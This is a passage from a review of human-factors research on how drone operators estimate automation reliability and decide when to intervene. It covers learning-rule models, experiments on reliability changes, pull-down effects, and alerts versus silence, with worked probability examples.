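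Any system that uses operators' stated estimates needs to account for whether the curve describes a real bias or only corrects the model. If the bias is real, an operator who thinks a drone has a 62% chance of reaching its goal would report about 80%. Software applying the 80% threshold from the earlier example would then leave that drone alone, although the operator's belief was well below the threshold. If the curve only corrects the model, adjusting the operator's number downwards would make a good estimate worse.

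### How well the model fits

Ceren divided the participants into five groups and tested each model on every group in turn, after fitting it to the other four. The table shows the total squared difference between each model's predictions and the probabilities participants stated. This measures how well the model imitates people, whether or not they were right.

| Model | Total squared error |
|---|---|
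| SARSA with spill-over and weighting | 341.9 |
| SARSA without them | 355.6 |
| Q-learning with spill-over and weighting | 358.1 |
| Q-learning without them | 379.5 |
| Random estimates | 891.2 |

Most of the improvement over random estimates comes from the learning rule. Spill-over and weighting together reduce SARSA's error by only about 4%, although the difference is statistically significant. Ceren chose the best form of spill-over by comparing errors on the test groups, so the winning model's reported error is probably a little too low.

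Random estimates are an easy standard to beat. If participants made four to six judgements per trial and the estimates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model that always predicted 0.50 would have a total error of roughly 460 to 600. SARSA does considerably better than that, but assuming the same number of judgements, its typical error for a single estimate is 26 to 32 percentage points. Although the model follows the average estimates across trials fairly closely, a supervisor could not use it to tell what a particular operator thinks about a particular flight.

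The evidence for spill-over is weak. In the best SARSA model, ε is 0.0004, so almost none of the reward reaches neighbouring sectors. In the best Q-learning model, ε is 0.81, which would mean that a loss affects the neighbours more than the sector where it happened. Both estimates come from the same participants, so the result depends heavily on the learning rule the researcher assumes.

An earlier analysis, Ceren's *Learning to Act Optimally in Partially Observable Multiagent Settings* (2016), separated the two additions more clearly. It reported Q-learning results for 43 participants and 20 trials, using a model that also had a separate term for forgetting. Weighting alone reduced the total error from 416.4 to 406.3, forgetting and spill-over without weighting reduced it to 409.3, and all three together reduced it to 401.4. The basic Q-learning model in the dissertation has a lower error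 than any of these, 379.5, so changes in how Ceren set up the model made more difference than the biases he was testing.

### Judging without control

The Georgia participants could not change the UAV's route, call it back or fly it themselves, so intervening had no downside for them to weigh. Nobody asked them how likely they were to succeed by taking over. The experiments therefore measure only one of the quantities in the threshold rule, the estimated probability that the UAV will reach its goal. A participant who raised an estimate from 0.33 to 0.39 on a route that would fail made a poor forecast, but with a threshold of 0.80 the error would not have changed the decision, because both estimates are below it.

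Other drone games give people a decision to make. *Behavioral Economics for Human-in-the-loop Control Systems Design* (2020) describes one in which a drone photographs traffic at ten road junctions and the operator chooses how many rounds to fly over each, up to eight. More rounds usually give better pictures, but each round carries a small risk of a crash that destroys the drone and ends the mission. If that risk were 1%, a drone flying all 80 rounds would have a 45% chance of surviving. The operator's choices depend on the value of another picture as well as on the perceived risk, so researchers cannot infer the operator's probability estimate from the choices alone. A combined experiment would ask operators for their estimate and then let them act on it.

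The game is also a narrow test of judgement. The participants were not experts, the grid had only 16 sectors, and the hostile UAV repeated one path that people could gradually learn. A real drone flies in changing weather and can fail in ways that may never recur. Goodie's *Curriculum vitae* (2023) lists no journal article after 2016 that repeats the work with trained operators or a more realistic flight.

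Being able to take control would also limit what people can learn. Participants in the Georgia game saw how every route ended, including those they thought hopeless. An operator who takes over because they doubt the drone usually doesn't find out whether it would have succeeded alone. Someone who is too pessimistic about flights over forest, and takes over every time, will never see the successful autonomous flights that could correct the mistake.

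## How do operators revise their estimate of the automation's reliability?

Operators have the best chance of learning how reliable a machine is when they see how every case turns out, including those where they overruled it. Jack Hutchinson and colleagues gave students this feedback in three experiments with the ship-identification task described earlier. Students accepted or rejected the decision aid's advice on each ship. The screen then showed the correct answer, whether or not they had followed the advice, and they gave a new estimate of the aid's reliability.

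### How estimates followed changes in reliability

The researchers recruited 260 undergraduates at the University of Western Australia. The later analysis by Strickland and colleagues excluded 20 who did not seem to engage with the estimates, for example because they gave long runs of 0%, 50% or 100%. In seven of the eight conditions, the aid's reliability changed without warning.

| Experiment | Ships per student | True reliability of the aid |
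|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 90% or 60% for the first 40 ships, then 75% |
| 2 | 160 | Switching between 95% and 55% every 40 ships, starting with either, or 75% throughout |
| 3 | 160 | 90% for 40 ships, then 30%, 50% or 70% for 40, then 90% for the last 80 |

Average estimates moved towards the true reliability, but they lagged behind it and never fully caught up. The most recent outcome had a large effect on estimates. *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022), which covers the two longer experiments, also reports that students gave lower estimates after a period when the aid performed poorly, even once it was performing well again.

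The way students gave their answers may explain some of the shortfall. The slider reset to 50% before each estimate, which stopped students from leaving their last answer in place. But people tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, so the reset could also have pulled high estimates down towards 50%.

The strong reaction to the latest outcome did not suit the way errors occurred in these experiments. The researchers fixed the number of errors in each block of eight or ten ships, so in the 90% phases of Experiment 3 the aid made exactly one error in every ten. If the order within a block was random, the aid had a 99% chance of being right after an error and an 89% chance after a correct answer. Within a stable phase, students should therefore have become slightly more confident after an error, but they became less confident. Outside the laboratory, failures often come in clusters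 because a sensor is dirty or the weather has turned, so reacting strongly to the latest one makes more sense.

### How far one failure should lower the estimate

Suppose an operator has watched a drone complete 18 of 20 flights, and it fails on the next one. How far the operator should lower their estimate of its reliability depends on whether the earlier flights still predict how it will perform.

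Bayesian counting assumes that they are. It treats the drone's reliability as a fixed number and gives every flight equal weight, however long ago it took place:

estimate = (successes + a) / (flights + a + b)

Here *a* and *b* represent the operator's initial belief, as if the operator had already seen *a* successes and *b* failures. Setting both to 1 gives a uniform prior, which treats every reliability from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After 18 successes and 2 failures, the estimate is 19/22, or 0.86. Another failure lowers it to 19/23, or 0.83.

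The delta rule moves the estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new outcome:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and α is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.2, the same failure lowers the estimate from 0.86 to 0.69. Older flights affect the estimate less because each flight counts for 80% as much as the one after it.

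If the drone's reliability stays at 90%, counting gives a more accurate estimate. After 100 flights, the counter's estimate will typically be off by about 3 percentage points. The delta rule's estimate will typically be off by about 10 points, however many flights the operator watches, because chance failures keep shifting it.

The delta rule is better when the drone's reliability changes. Suppose it drops to 50% after the first 20 flights, perhaps because a camera has come loose. Starting from 0.86, the delta rule's estimate will on average be within 5 percentage points of the new reliability after nine more flights. The counter's estimate will take 138 flights, because the counter still gives the 20 good flights full weight.

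With the 80% threshold from the earlier example, an operator who counts will leave the drone in control after the failure, while one who follows the delta rule will take over. The second operator then sees no more autonomous flights, so the estimate may stay at 0.69. A single unlucky flight can therefore stop an operator from using a reliable drone for a long time.

### Which learning rule describes people best

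Strickland and colleagues fitted both rules and several alternatives to each student's estimates. One alternative was a two-speed version of the delta rule, which keeps a slow estimate and a fast one. The person reports the slow estimate unless the two differ by more than a set amount, which suggests that something has changed.

In the condition that began at 95% reliability, the fitted values averaged 0.03 for the slow rate, 0.35 for the fast rate and 0.30 for the switching threshold. If both estimates start at 0.86, one failure lowers the slow estimate to 0.83 and the fast one to 0.56. The gap between them is below 0.30, so the person reports 0.83. A second failure lowers the fast estimate to 0.36 and widens the gap to 0.45, so the person reports 0.36. If the aid is right next time, the gap falls back below 0.30 and the reported estimate rises to 0.81.

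Swings that large may be reasonable, even if they look erratic, because two failures in a row are good evidence that reliability has changed. If failures are independent, two in a row are about 80 times as likely at 55% reliability as at 95%. The slow rate of 0.03 also helps to explain why estimates lagged. At that rate, a person needs about 23 outcomes to close half the gap between an old estimate and a new reliability, and would close only about 70% of it during a 40-ship phase.

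Other models assume that people consult their memories instead of keeping a running estimate. In one, a person recalls a single past case, more often a recent one, and judges by that. In another, the person relies either on the latest case or on the average of all of them. In a third, called contingent sampling, the person looks for earlier moments that resembled the present one. For example, if the aid has just been right and then wrong, the person recalls what happened next the last few times it was right and then wrong.

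The remaining learning model follows the principle "if it ain't broke, don't fix it". The person keeps an estimate until the evidence against it is strong enough, then decides when the reliability changed and bases a new estimate only on outcomes since then. Estimates therefore change in occasional steps. The person can also decide later that a supposed change never happened.

The researchers compared the models using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that falls with a closer fit and rises with each extra parameter. Lower scores are better, and a difference of more than 10 points conventionally counts as very strong evidence. The two-speed delta rule had the lowest total in seven of the eight conditions, by 87 to 375 points over the runner-up. In the condition that began at 55%, the model in which people recall a single case won by 515 points. That result depended heavily on one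 student with an unusual pattern of answers, and without that student, the two-speed rule came first.

Bayesian counting trailed the two-speed rule by between 376 and 2,645 points in the seven conditions where that rule did best. Even when the aid's reliability was constant at 75%, as counting assumes, counting scored slightly worse than a baseline that assumes students never change their estimates. Students kept reacting to the latest outcome, which a model that weights all outcomes equally cannot reproduce.

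The two-speed rule fitted students' reactions to the latest outcome as well as their long-term learning. The ordinary delta rule could fit only one at a time, because a learning rate high enough to match the reactions made earlier outcomes lose influence too quickly, while a rate low enough to match the long-term learning made the reactions too weak.

Large differences between people are not visible in these totals. For 83% of the students, one model was clearly better than all the others. The published percentages for each condition imply the following numbers.

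| Model | Students it described best |
|---|---|
| Two-speed delta rule | 64 |
| No learning | 40 |
| Revision only when the estimate seems broken | 30 |
| Ordinary delta rule | 27 |
| Recalling one past case | 18 |
| Recalling the latest case or the average | 14 |
| Bayesian counting | 4 |
| Contingent sampling | 1 |
| No clear winner | 42 |

The winning model best described only about a third of the 198 students with a clear result. Forty of the 198, about a fifth, showed no sign of learning. Some may not have been trying, but learning also had little benefit in certain conditions. Nine of the 40 were in the group whose aid was 90% reliable except for one period at 70%, and a fixed estimate of 85% would have worked well enough for them.

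The ranking is also limited evidence of how people form their estimates, because recalling many past cases and averaging them, with more weight on recent ones, would give almost the same result as the delta rule. The evidence that people give recent outcomes extra weight is much stronger than the evidence about how they do it.

Strickland and colleagues point out that identifying ships was the students' only task. Operators with other tasks may stop tracking the automation and rely on their last estimate. Experienced operators may also revise their estimates less readily, since the students saw at most 160 cases, while earlier studies that supported stepwise revision used thousands. The aid's errors were also unrelated to the ship's features. A drone's failures usually have a pattern, so an operator who sees one crash into a tree should lower the estimate for forest flights much more than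 for flights over open ground. The models in the comparison keep a single running estimate for all conditions.

### Small, silent losses of reliability

A fall in reliability from 95% to 55% is hard to miss. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment with much smaller falls. Sixty people checked smartphone screens for scratches with an aid that was initially either 75% or 90% reliable. After a training phase of at least 60 screens, the aid's reliability stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points. Participants then checked 100 more screens. They had no vehicle to take over, and instead pressed a "Failure" button if they judged that the aid had got worse.

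The researchers estimated the loss at which half of the participants would have reported a failure after a given number of screens. After 40 screens, this loss was about 10 points with either aid. After 100 screens, it was 2.5 points with the 75% aid and 4.6 points with the 90% aid. Tan and colleagues suggest that people with a reliable aid attribute early errors to bad luck, so they need more evidence before they report a problem.

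Participants with the less reliable aid pressed the button more readily whether or not there was a fault, so their higher detection rate doesn't show that people are better at spotting a decline in a poor aid. In the fitted model, by the end of the 100 screens, a typical participant had about a 31% chance of reporting a failure when nothing had changed with the 75% aid, and about a 9% chance with the 90% aid. With a 5-point loss of reliability, the chances rose to about 68% and 55%. Real losses were easier to distinguish from ordinary errors with the more reliable aid, probably because a fall from 90% to 85% increases the number of errors by half, while a fall from 75% to 70% increases it by only a fifth.

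These participants knew that the aid might get worse, and their task was to watch for it. An operator who is busy with a search and has no reason to expect a decline would probably take longer to notice one.

### What a clean record cannot show

Experience is a poor guide to how often rare failures happen. A drone that fails on 2% of its flights has a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of completing 30 in a row, and one that fails on 5% has a 21% chance. An operator who initially thought the two failure rates equally likely should, after 30 flights without a failure, put the chance that the drone has the lower rate at only 72%.

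To be 95% sure, the operator would need to see 95 flights in a row without a failure. Even the better drone would manage that only 15% of the time, so the operator would usually see some failures and need more than 95 flights.

The difference between a 2% and a 5% failure rate matters when failures are serious, but is irrelevant if the only question is whether the drone's chance of success is above 80%. If a failure means a crash that the operator values at minus 1,000 points, the expected loss per flight is 20 points at the 2% rate and 50 at the 5% rate. After 30 flights without a failure, an operator has little basis for telling which of those risks they are taking.

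An operator's confidence after a run of clean flights depends on their learning rule. Starting from 50%, an operator who follows a delta rule with a rate of 0.2 will be 99.9% sure after 30 clean flights that the next one will succeed. An operator who uses Bayesian updating with a uniform prior will be 97% sure. Thirty clean flights don't come close to justifying 99.9% confidence, since a drone that fails on almost one flight in ten has a 5% chance of 30 successes in a row.

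People do not always become so confident. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* reports that, in an experiment on loan decisions, participants who had received only correct recommendations rated the recommendations' reliability at 86% on average. Those who had experienced a failure rated it at 83%. The article describes the gap between rated and experienced reliability as a common problem that can lead people to underuse good advice. But a Bayesian estimate that starts from a uniform prior would also be 86% after five correct recommendations, and such caution would be reasonable with so little evidence.

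*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* offers a different explanation for why people often underestimate imperfect automation, which is that they expect a machine to be flawless and so give its errors too much weight. That could account for low ratings after a failure, but not for the 86% rating from people who had seen no failures. People in the loan experiment also trusted advice from a human more than advice from software, whereas people who expected machines to be flawless would trust the software more.

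### Being told the reliability beforehand

Outside information can partly make up for an operator's limited experience. A manufacturer with records of several thousand flights can distinguish a 2% failure rate from a 5% one and tell the operator the rate before the first mission.

The students in Experiment 3 were told that the aid had been 90% reliable in the past. In the two-speed model that Strickland and colleagues fitted, their average starting estimates of its reliability were between 0.77 and 0.84, depending on the group. In Experiment 2, where students were not told about the aid's past reliability, the averages were between 0.67 and 0.74. The statement seems to have raised expectations without fully persuading students. This comparison is loose because the two experiments used different students and the starting estimates come from a model.

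A stated reliability figure may have even less influence on behaviour. In a driving study, *Impact of Device Reliability and Route Exposure on Navigational Performance*, researchers described a navigation aid's reliability to drivers as high or low before they used it. The description had no significant effect on speed, distance, time or success. Performance improved as drivers repeated the task, and the researchers argue that experience with the route and the aid mattered more than the stated reliability. The outcomes measured driving, though, so drivers could have believed the description without driving differently.

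In Bayesian counting, an operator can treat a stated reliability as a set of imaginary earlier flights. An operator who gives a 90% claim little weight might count it as nine successes and one failure, while one who gives it a lot of weight might count it as 90 successes and 10 failures. Suppose the drone then fails on three of its first five flights. The first operator's estimate drops to 73% and the second's to 88%. If the claim is accurate and the failures were bad luck, the second operator is closer to the truth. But if the drone is unsuited to local conditions and succeeds on only 12 of its first 40 flights, the first operator's estimate falls to 42% while the second's is still 73%. The right weight depends on how closely the manufacturer's tests resemble the mission and how many tests there were.

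### Judging several vehicles at once

When one of four drones fails, the operator has to decide whether the failure is evidence about the reliability of the other three. Researchers use the terms "pull-down effect" and "contagion" for cases where one unreliable machine lowers people's trust in reliable ones nearby.

In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) had 36 participants do a tracking task in a simulated UAV flight while monitoring two gauges, each with its own automated aid. The aids differed in reliability, but participants seemed to form one judgement of the whole system instead of a separate judgement of each aid.

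In *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?* (*Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*), Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues tested whether this also happens to experienced pilots. The participants were 13 active and retired fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator, according to Dolan's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (2024). Each flew six missions with four UAVs. One UAV was unreliable in four of the missions, and all four worked perfectly in the other two.

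In Mator and Piper's *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, a faulty UAV lagged behind the formation and then corrected itself. If the pilot did not report the error within 20 seconds, an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset. At the end of the mission, the pilot chose which of the four UAVs to rely on to strike a ground target. The pilot then rated their trust in the UAVs on a seven-point scale, but did not estimate probabilities.

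The unreliable UAV did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the others, although dealing with it increased their mental workload. The researchers also gave the UAVs different names and suggested that they had different capabilities, to see whether this would help pilots judge them separately, but it made no detectable difference. Lyons told Dolan that the missions may not have given pilots enough reason to pay attention to the UAV types.

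With only 13 pilots, the study could easily have missed a small or moderate pull-down effect, and Lyons called for replication. The study also can't show that expertise protects people from the effect, because the pilots also had a different task from the participants with the gauges. At most one UAV per mission made a visible error, and someone identified it if the pilot missed it. The participants with the gauges had two aids to compare while they did the tracking task, so they may have found it harder to remember which aid had made the mistakes.

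People can also have good reason to judge a group of machines as a whole. Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*, studied robot swarms, whose members coordinate by responding to their nearest neighbours. In their online experiment, people were less willing to rely on a swarm as more of its members deteriorated, even after the researchers controlled for how many targets the swarm found. Some loss of trust could be justified even if the swarm's results have not yet suffered, because a faulty robot can cause errors in the robots around it.

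Whether a failure should count against other drones depends on its likely cause. Suppose four drones have just received the same software update. The operator thinks there is a 90% chance that the update is sound, in which case each drone will complete 95% of its flights, and a 10% chance that it is faulty, in which case each will complete only 60%. Before take-off, each drone therefore has about a 92% chance of completing its flight. If the first one fails, the chance that the update is faulty rises from 10% to 47%, and the chance of success for each of the others falls to 79%. That is just below the 80% threshold, so the operator should consider taking over from the other three drones, even though none of them has failed. If the operator then learns that the first drone had hit a bird, its failure is no longer evidence about the software, and the estimate for the other three should return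 to 92%.

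## Do operators act on their estimates?

An operator who requires at least an 80% chance of success to leave a drone in control should take over if they estimate its chance at 79%. To test whether people do this, researchers must let them choose between leaving a vehicle in control and intervening. People's opinion of the vehicle's ability does influence their choice, but they also consider the vehicle's apparent goal and how well they could manage without it.

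### Ability and intention

In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, 400 people took part online in a series of search missions with a simulated UAV, followed by mapping and firefighting missions. In each mission, the UAV could go to one of two locations. In a search, one location might have a few targets in clear weather and the other more targets in a thunderstorm. Participants said which location they preferred, then predicted where the UAV would go and whether it would succeed. They could then let the UAV decide or give up 3 points to choose the location themselves.

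The software came in four versions, which combined high or low ability with a bold or cautious attitude to risk. In the search missions, the more able versions always succeeded in clear weather, and succeeded 83% of the time in rain and 66% in a thunderstorm. The less able ones succeeded 66% of the time in clear weather and never in rain or storms. The attitude to risk came from a formula for the value of a prize of *o* points:

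U(o) = (1 − e^(−αo)) / α

The cautious versions used an α of 0.8, which makes a ten-point prize worth only 2% more than a five-point one. The bold versions used an α of −0.2, which makes the ten-point prize worth almost four times as much as the five-point one. Each version chose the location with the higher expected value, with prizes valued according to its own α.

Participants who took over chose the UAV's destination but did not fly it by hand, so taking over mainly helped when the UAV had the wrong aims. Because taking over deducted 3 points, the decision also depended on the UAV's ability. For example, a UAV might be about to fly to a stormy location offering 9 points when a clear one offers 6. Assume it performs equally well whoever picks the destination. With a more able UAV, the storm is worth 5.9 points on average and the clear location 6, so the participant would lose 3 points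 to gain 0.1 and should not take over. With a less able UAV, the storm is worth nothing and the clear location 4 points, so the participant should take over.

Participants also rated the UAV's ability, its willingness to take risks and their overall trust in it. Among the 200 who knew that their partner was a robot, the ability and risk ratings both helped to predict the choice, but the effect of the risk rating depended on the participant's own preference. The table shows the chance, calculated from the published model, that a typical participant who rated the UAV's ability at 50 out of 100 would leave it in control. The two risk ratings in the table are the averages for the cautious and bold versions.

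| Location the participant preferred | UAV's appetite for risk rated 42 | UAV's appetite for risk rated 66 |
|---|---|---|
| The safer one | 75% | 66% |
| The riskier one | 60% | 72% |

Participants were more willing to leave the UAV in control when it seemed to share their attitude to risk. Its rated ability had a smaller effect, perhaps because participants who took over still had the same aircraft. Raising the ability rating from 29 to 52, the averages for the less able and more able versions, adds only about 5 percentage points to the chance of leaving the UAV in control.

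A model that used only overall trust fitted the choices much worse than the full model, by 60 points on the Bayesian information criterion. Leaving out the intention rating worsened the fit by 67 points, and leaving out the ability rating worsened it by 28. People who trusted the UAV more than their intention and ability ratings would predict were also more likely to leave it in control. However, participants gave their ratings after choosing, and in the search missions after seeing the result, so some may have adjusted their opinion of the UAV to fit what they had just done.

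The experimenters told the other 200 participants that a person would be choosing the locations, although the same software chose them. These participants reported more trust in their partner but were not significantly more likely to leave it in control.

Judgements of ability and intention also carried over differently to new missions. Ability ratings changed less between searching and mapping, which both involved taking photographs in bad weather, than between searching and firefighting. Ratings of risk appetite changed less between searching and firefighting, which both offered a choice between a safer and a riskier location, than between searching and mapping. The differences were small, but they suggest that operators do not simply transfer one overall opinion of a familiar drone to a new job.

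Participants forecast success only as a yes or no, so the experiment cannot show whether someone who puts the chance of success at 70% is more likely to take over than someone who puts it at 85%.

### Self-confidence

Choosing a destination takes little skill, so participants in that game did not need to consider how well they could fly. In most real takeovers, operators do need to consider their own skill. John Lee and Neville Moray studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant, which they could control by hand or leave to automation. *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* summarises their 1992 paper as finding that people were more likely to rely on the machine when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in themselves.

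That comparison resembles the threshold rule, but trust and self-confidence ratings are not probabilities, and the rule also accounts for the downsides of taking over. The influence could also run the other way, because people who often take manual control get more practice at it and may become more confident as a result.

Sensible operators can look irrational if a study ignores their confidence in themselves. Suppose the points are the same as in the earlier threshold example. One operator gives a drone a 70% chance of success and themselves a 75% chance. Their threshold is 65%, so they leave the drone alone. A colleague gives the same drone an 80% chance and themselves a 95% chance. Their threshold is 85%, so they take over. A researcher who recorded only the estimates for the drone would see the operator who rated the drone higher intervene, and might conclude that estimates have no effect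 on decisions.

Cummings, Li and Zhu (2022), in *Modeling operator self-assessment in human-autonomy teaming settings*, treat operators' self-assessments as something to model in their own right. They draw on research into hidden Markov models, which infer a sequence of unobserved states from a sequence of visible actions. Suppose an operator keeps switching between the map and the video before taking manual control. If people usually do this when they are unsure of themselves, the model raises its probability that the operator is unsure, then updates that probability after the next action.

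Some operators probably misjudge their own abilities more than others. Cummings and colleagues cite a 1999 paper on how people who lack skill can fail to recognise it and so overrate themselves. They also cite a news report that investigators blamed a pilot's overconfidence for the crash of a Reaper drone in Afghanistan. If less skilled drone operators overrate themselves, some of those most eager to take over may be among the least likely to succeed.

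### Confidence in dangerous situations

Operators also need to know when to doubt their own decisions. Wheatcroft, Jump and colleagues tested this in *Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS) Operators’ Accuracy and Confidence of Decisions*, with 60 people in four equal groups: professional pilots, private pilots, video-game players and people with no flying or gaming experience. Participants watched a 33-minute video of a simulated UAV cargo flight from Liverpool to Blackpool. The video stopped 21 times, and each time they had 45 seconds to choose one of three responses and rate their confidence in it from 1 to 10. The options always included leaving the UAV in control and taking over, but participants never flew it themselves. Two experts on piloting UAVs had verified the best answer to each problem.

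The researchers classed seven of the decisions as low danger, seven as medium and seven as high. The table shows average confidence scores per decision, calculated from the totals.

| Danger | Correct decisions out of 7 | Average confidence out of 10 | Correlation between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.1 | 8.1 | 0.40 |
| Medium | 5.3 | 8.0 | 0.23 |
| High | 4.3 | 7.5 | 0.07 |

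Confidence and accuracy were both lower at high danger but did not differ significantly between low and medium danger. The correlation in the last column measures whether each person was more confident about the decisions they got right, which is similar to resolution. At high danger it was close to zero, so a person's confidence was almost no guide to which of their decisions were right. Each person's correlation is based on only seven decisions, so individual results are very imprecise.

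Professional pilots were the most confident, averaging 8.6 out of 10, followed by game players at 8.2, private pilots at 7.6 and the inexperienced group at 7.0. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. Wheatcroft and colleagues suggest that game players could be good recruits, partly because the correlation between their confidence and accuracy at high danger was 0.27, compared with 0.04 for professional pilots. This is weak evidence for recruiting game players, because the effect of danger on the correlation did not differ significantly between the groups.

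More conscientious people were more confident, and people who scored higher on neuroticism were less confident, but neither trait was related to accuracy. Two equally skilled operators could therefore have different thresholds for taking over because of their personalities.

The paper also reports that people were much more confident when they left the UAV in control than when they intervened, with average scores of 38.3 and 16.3. This gap is probably an artefact of adding up the ratings, which gives a higher total to the option people chose more often. For the high-danger decisions, the two scores add up exactly to each group's total confidence. For the low-danger decisions, professional pilots scored 43.6 for leaving the UAV in control and 19.2 for intervening. Each decision could add at most 10, so those totals require about five decisions to leave the UAV in control and two to intervene,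 which accounts for all seven low-danger decisions.

If everyone's decisions divided that way, average confidence at low danger was 7.8 for leaving the UAV in control and 8.6 for intervening. At high danger, the averages were 7.5 and 7.4. Danger seems to have lowered confidence mainly in interventions, but there were only two interventions at each danger level, so the particular problems in the video could explain the drop.

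Earlier research on risk is also inconsistent. Wheatcroft and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which people tended not to rely on automation when risk was high, and a 2011 study in which people relied less on a human helper and preferred an automated one when risk was high. Danger can reduce operators' confidence in both the machine and themselves, so its effect on takeovers depends on which falls more.

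### Is there an intervention threshold?

Someone watching a paused video does not have to decide whether to act, as an operator does. *Human Perceptions of Reliability of Autonomous Drone Systems Under Dynamic Disturbances* (2026) describes a hardware-in-the-loop experiment, which connects real equipment to a simulation. Participants watched an autonomous drone while the experimenters disturbed its motion by controlled amounts. The participants could not steer the drone, but they could trigger an emergency landing.

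The strength of the disturbance significantly affected whether people intervened, but reaction times did not differ notably. The paper describes perceived risk as decisive and infers that participants had an implicit decision threshold.

A threshold would explain the result, but so would a gradual increase in each person's tendency to intervene. If ten people each had a sharp cut-off at a different strength of disturbance, the share who intervened would rise steadily from 10% to 100% as the disturbance grew. Ten people with no cut-off, who each became slightly more likely to intervene at every step, would produce the same group results. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to test each person several times at each strength.

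Even if an operator always landed the drone once disturbances reached a certain strength, this would not show what chance of staying up they require. Someone who lands in strong gusts might think the drone has a 60% chance of staying up and require 70%, or think it has an 85% chance and require 90%. Perceived risk can also combine the chance of a crash with how bad the crash would be. If finishing the flight gains 100 points, an emergency landing loses 10 and a crash over a field loses 400, the operator should land when the chance of finishing is below 78%. If a crash over a street loses 900, the threshold rises to 89%. The same operator could then keep flying in a gust over the field and land in an identical gust over the street, with the same estimate of the drone's chances.

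The reaction times don't support the claim that operators use a threshold. In many models of decision-making, people take longer to decide when the evidence is close to their threshold, but operators didn't clearly slow down at intermediate disturbances. This doesn't rule out a threshold, since the experiment may not have been sensitive enough to detect a slowdown.

### Conflicting information

Operators can also face two sources that disagree about whether there is any danger. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Andersson and Othman (2026) studied this with 33 participants. Participants watched videos of an autonomous ground vehicle carrying supplies while a UAV scouted about ten seconds ahead. When the ground vehicle reached a narrow gap beside a parked truck or between piles of logs, it stopped and prompted them to let it continue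 autonomously or take control themselves. The screen showed the vehicle's current view beside the UAV's earlier picture.

In some scenarios, the ground vehicle's view and the UAV's picture both showed a clear path. In others, the ground vehicle's view showed a clear path but the UAV's picture showed a truck or logs in the way. Participants were more likely to take over when the views conflicted, but they did not take significantly longer to decide. They never had to drive, because each scenario ended as soon as they chose.

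The path was clear in all the conflicting scenarios, so those takeovers were unnecessary, but they weren't necessarily bad decisions. Suppose one path in ten is blocked. The UAV's picture shows an obstacle on 95% of blocked paths and 5% of clear ones, and the ground vehicle's view has the same rates, with independent errors. If both views show a clear path, the chance that it is blocked is about 0.03%. If they conflict, the chance is 10%. A rise that large may well justify a takeover if hitting a truck is much worse than briefly driving manually.

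The participants never saw what happened next, so they could not learn which view to trust. In real use, an operator might discover that the UAV's pictures were often out of date and start to rely on them less. Andersson and Othman propose showing the time difference between the two views, which would help an operator judge whether an obstacle could have moved.

In the conflicting scenarios, frequent drivers and people with a strong sense of direction tended to take longer and report more confidence in their own judgement. This fits the idea that people with relevant experience put more weight on their own assessment. But the sample was small, and the experiment did not test whether these participants would have driven the vehicle better.

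### Alerts and silence

A warning aid can be believable when it sounds an alert but not when it stays silent, or the reverse, and a single estimate of its reliability does not capture this difference. For example, two collision-warning aids could each be right in 80 of 100 encounters, with a real hazard in 50 of the 100. One could raise 18 false alarms and miss 2 hazards, while the other raises 2 false alarms and misses 18 hazards.

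| Aid | Chance of a hazard after an alert | Chance of a hazard after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Prone to false alarms | 73% | 6% |
| Prone to misses | 94% | 27% |

An operator should be readier to act on an alert from the aid that is prone to misses, and readier to carry on when the aid that is prone to false alarms is silent. Even if hazards occurred in only 2% of encounters, and each aid kept the same hit and false-alarm rates, the chance of a hazard after an alert would still differ, at 25% with the miss-prone aid and 5% with the other.

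Researchers call acting on an alert "compliance". In this kind of experiment, they use "reliance" more narrowly than usual to mean carrying on without checking or intervening when the aid is silent. *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (2006) examined this distinction in two experiments where people navigated a simulated UAV, searched for targets and monitored its systems. False alarms mainly affected compliance, and misses mainly affected reliance.

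Reliance is harder to observe than compliance because it often consists of doing nothing. But someone who doubts that an aid will report every fault has to keep checking the gauges, even if they never touch the controls. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) therefore studied where people looked while an automated aid monitored the aircraft's systems. Some participants had a perfect aid, and others had one that was 60% reliable.

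False alarms may also affect people more than misses do just because they are easier to notice. An alarm interrupts the operator, while a missed hazard can pass unnoticed. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, published in *Human Factors*. In their experiment, 68 people monitored simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid that was prone either to misses or to false alarms, and the researchers made the two kinds of error equally noticeable.

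Both kinds of error reduced trust by similar amounts, but they had opposite effects on behaviour. People complied with alerts more when the aid was prone to misses, and relied on its silence more when it was prone to false alarms. Accurate estimates should move people in this direction, so ignoring more alerts from an aid that often gives false alarms is not by itself a sign of poor judgement. Judging whether people adjusted by the right amount would require comparing their behaviour with the aid's error rates and the consequences of each kind of mistake.

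The result also helps explain why general trust ratings can predict behaviour so poorly. Someone may give two aids the same low rating, yet obey one's alarms and feel safe when the other is silent. *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* reports a similar split in a simulated agricultural vehicle, where the effect of each type of error depended on whether the aid was sounding an alarm. An operator who can give only one probability should give the chance of a hazard in the present situation, because a single figure for the aid's overall reliability would not distinguish alerts from silence.

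### Workload and responsibility

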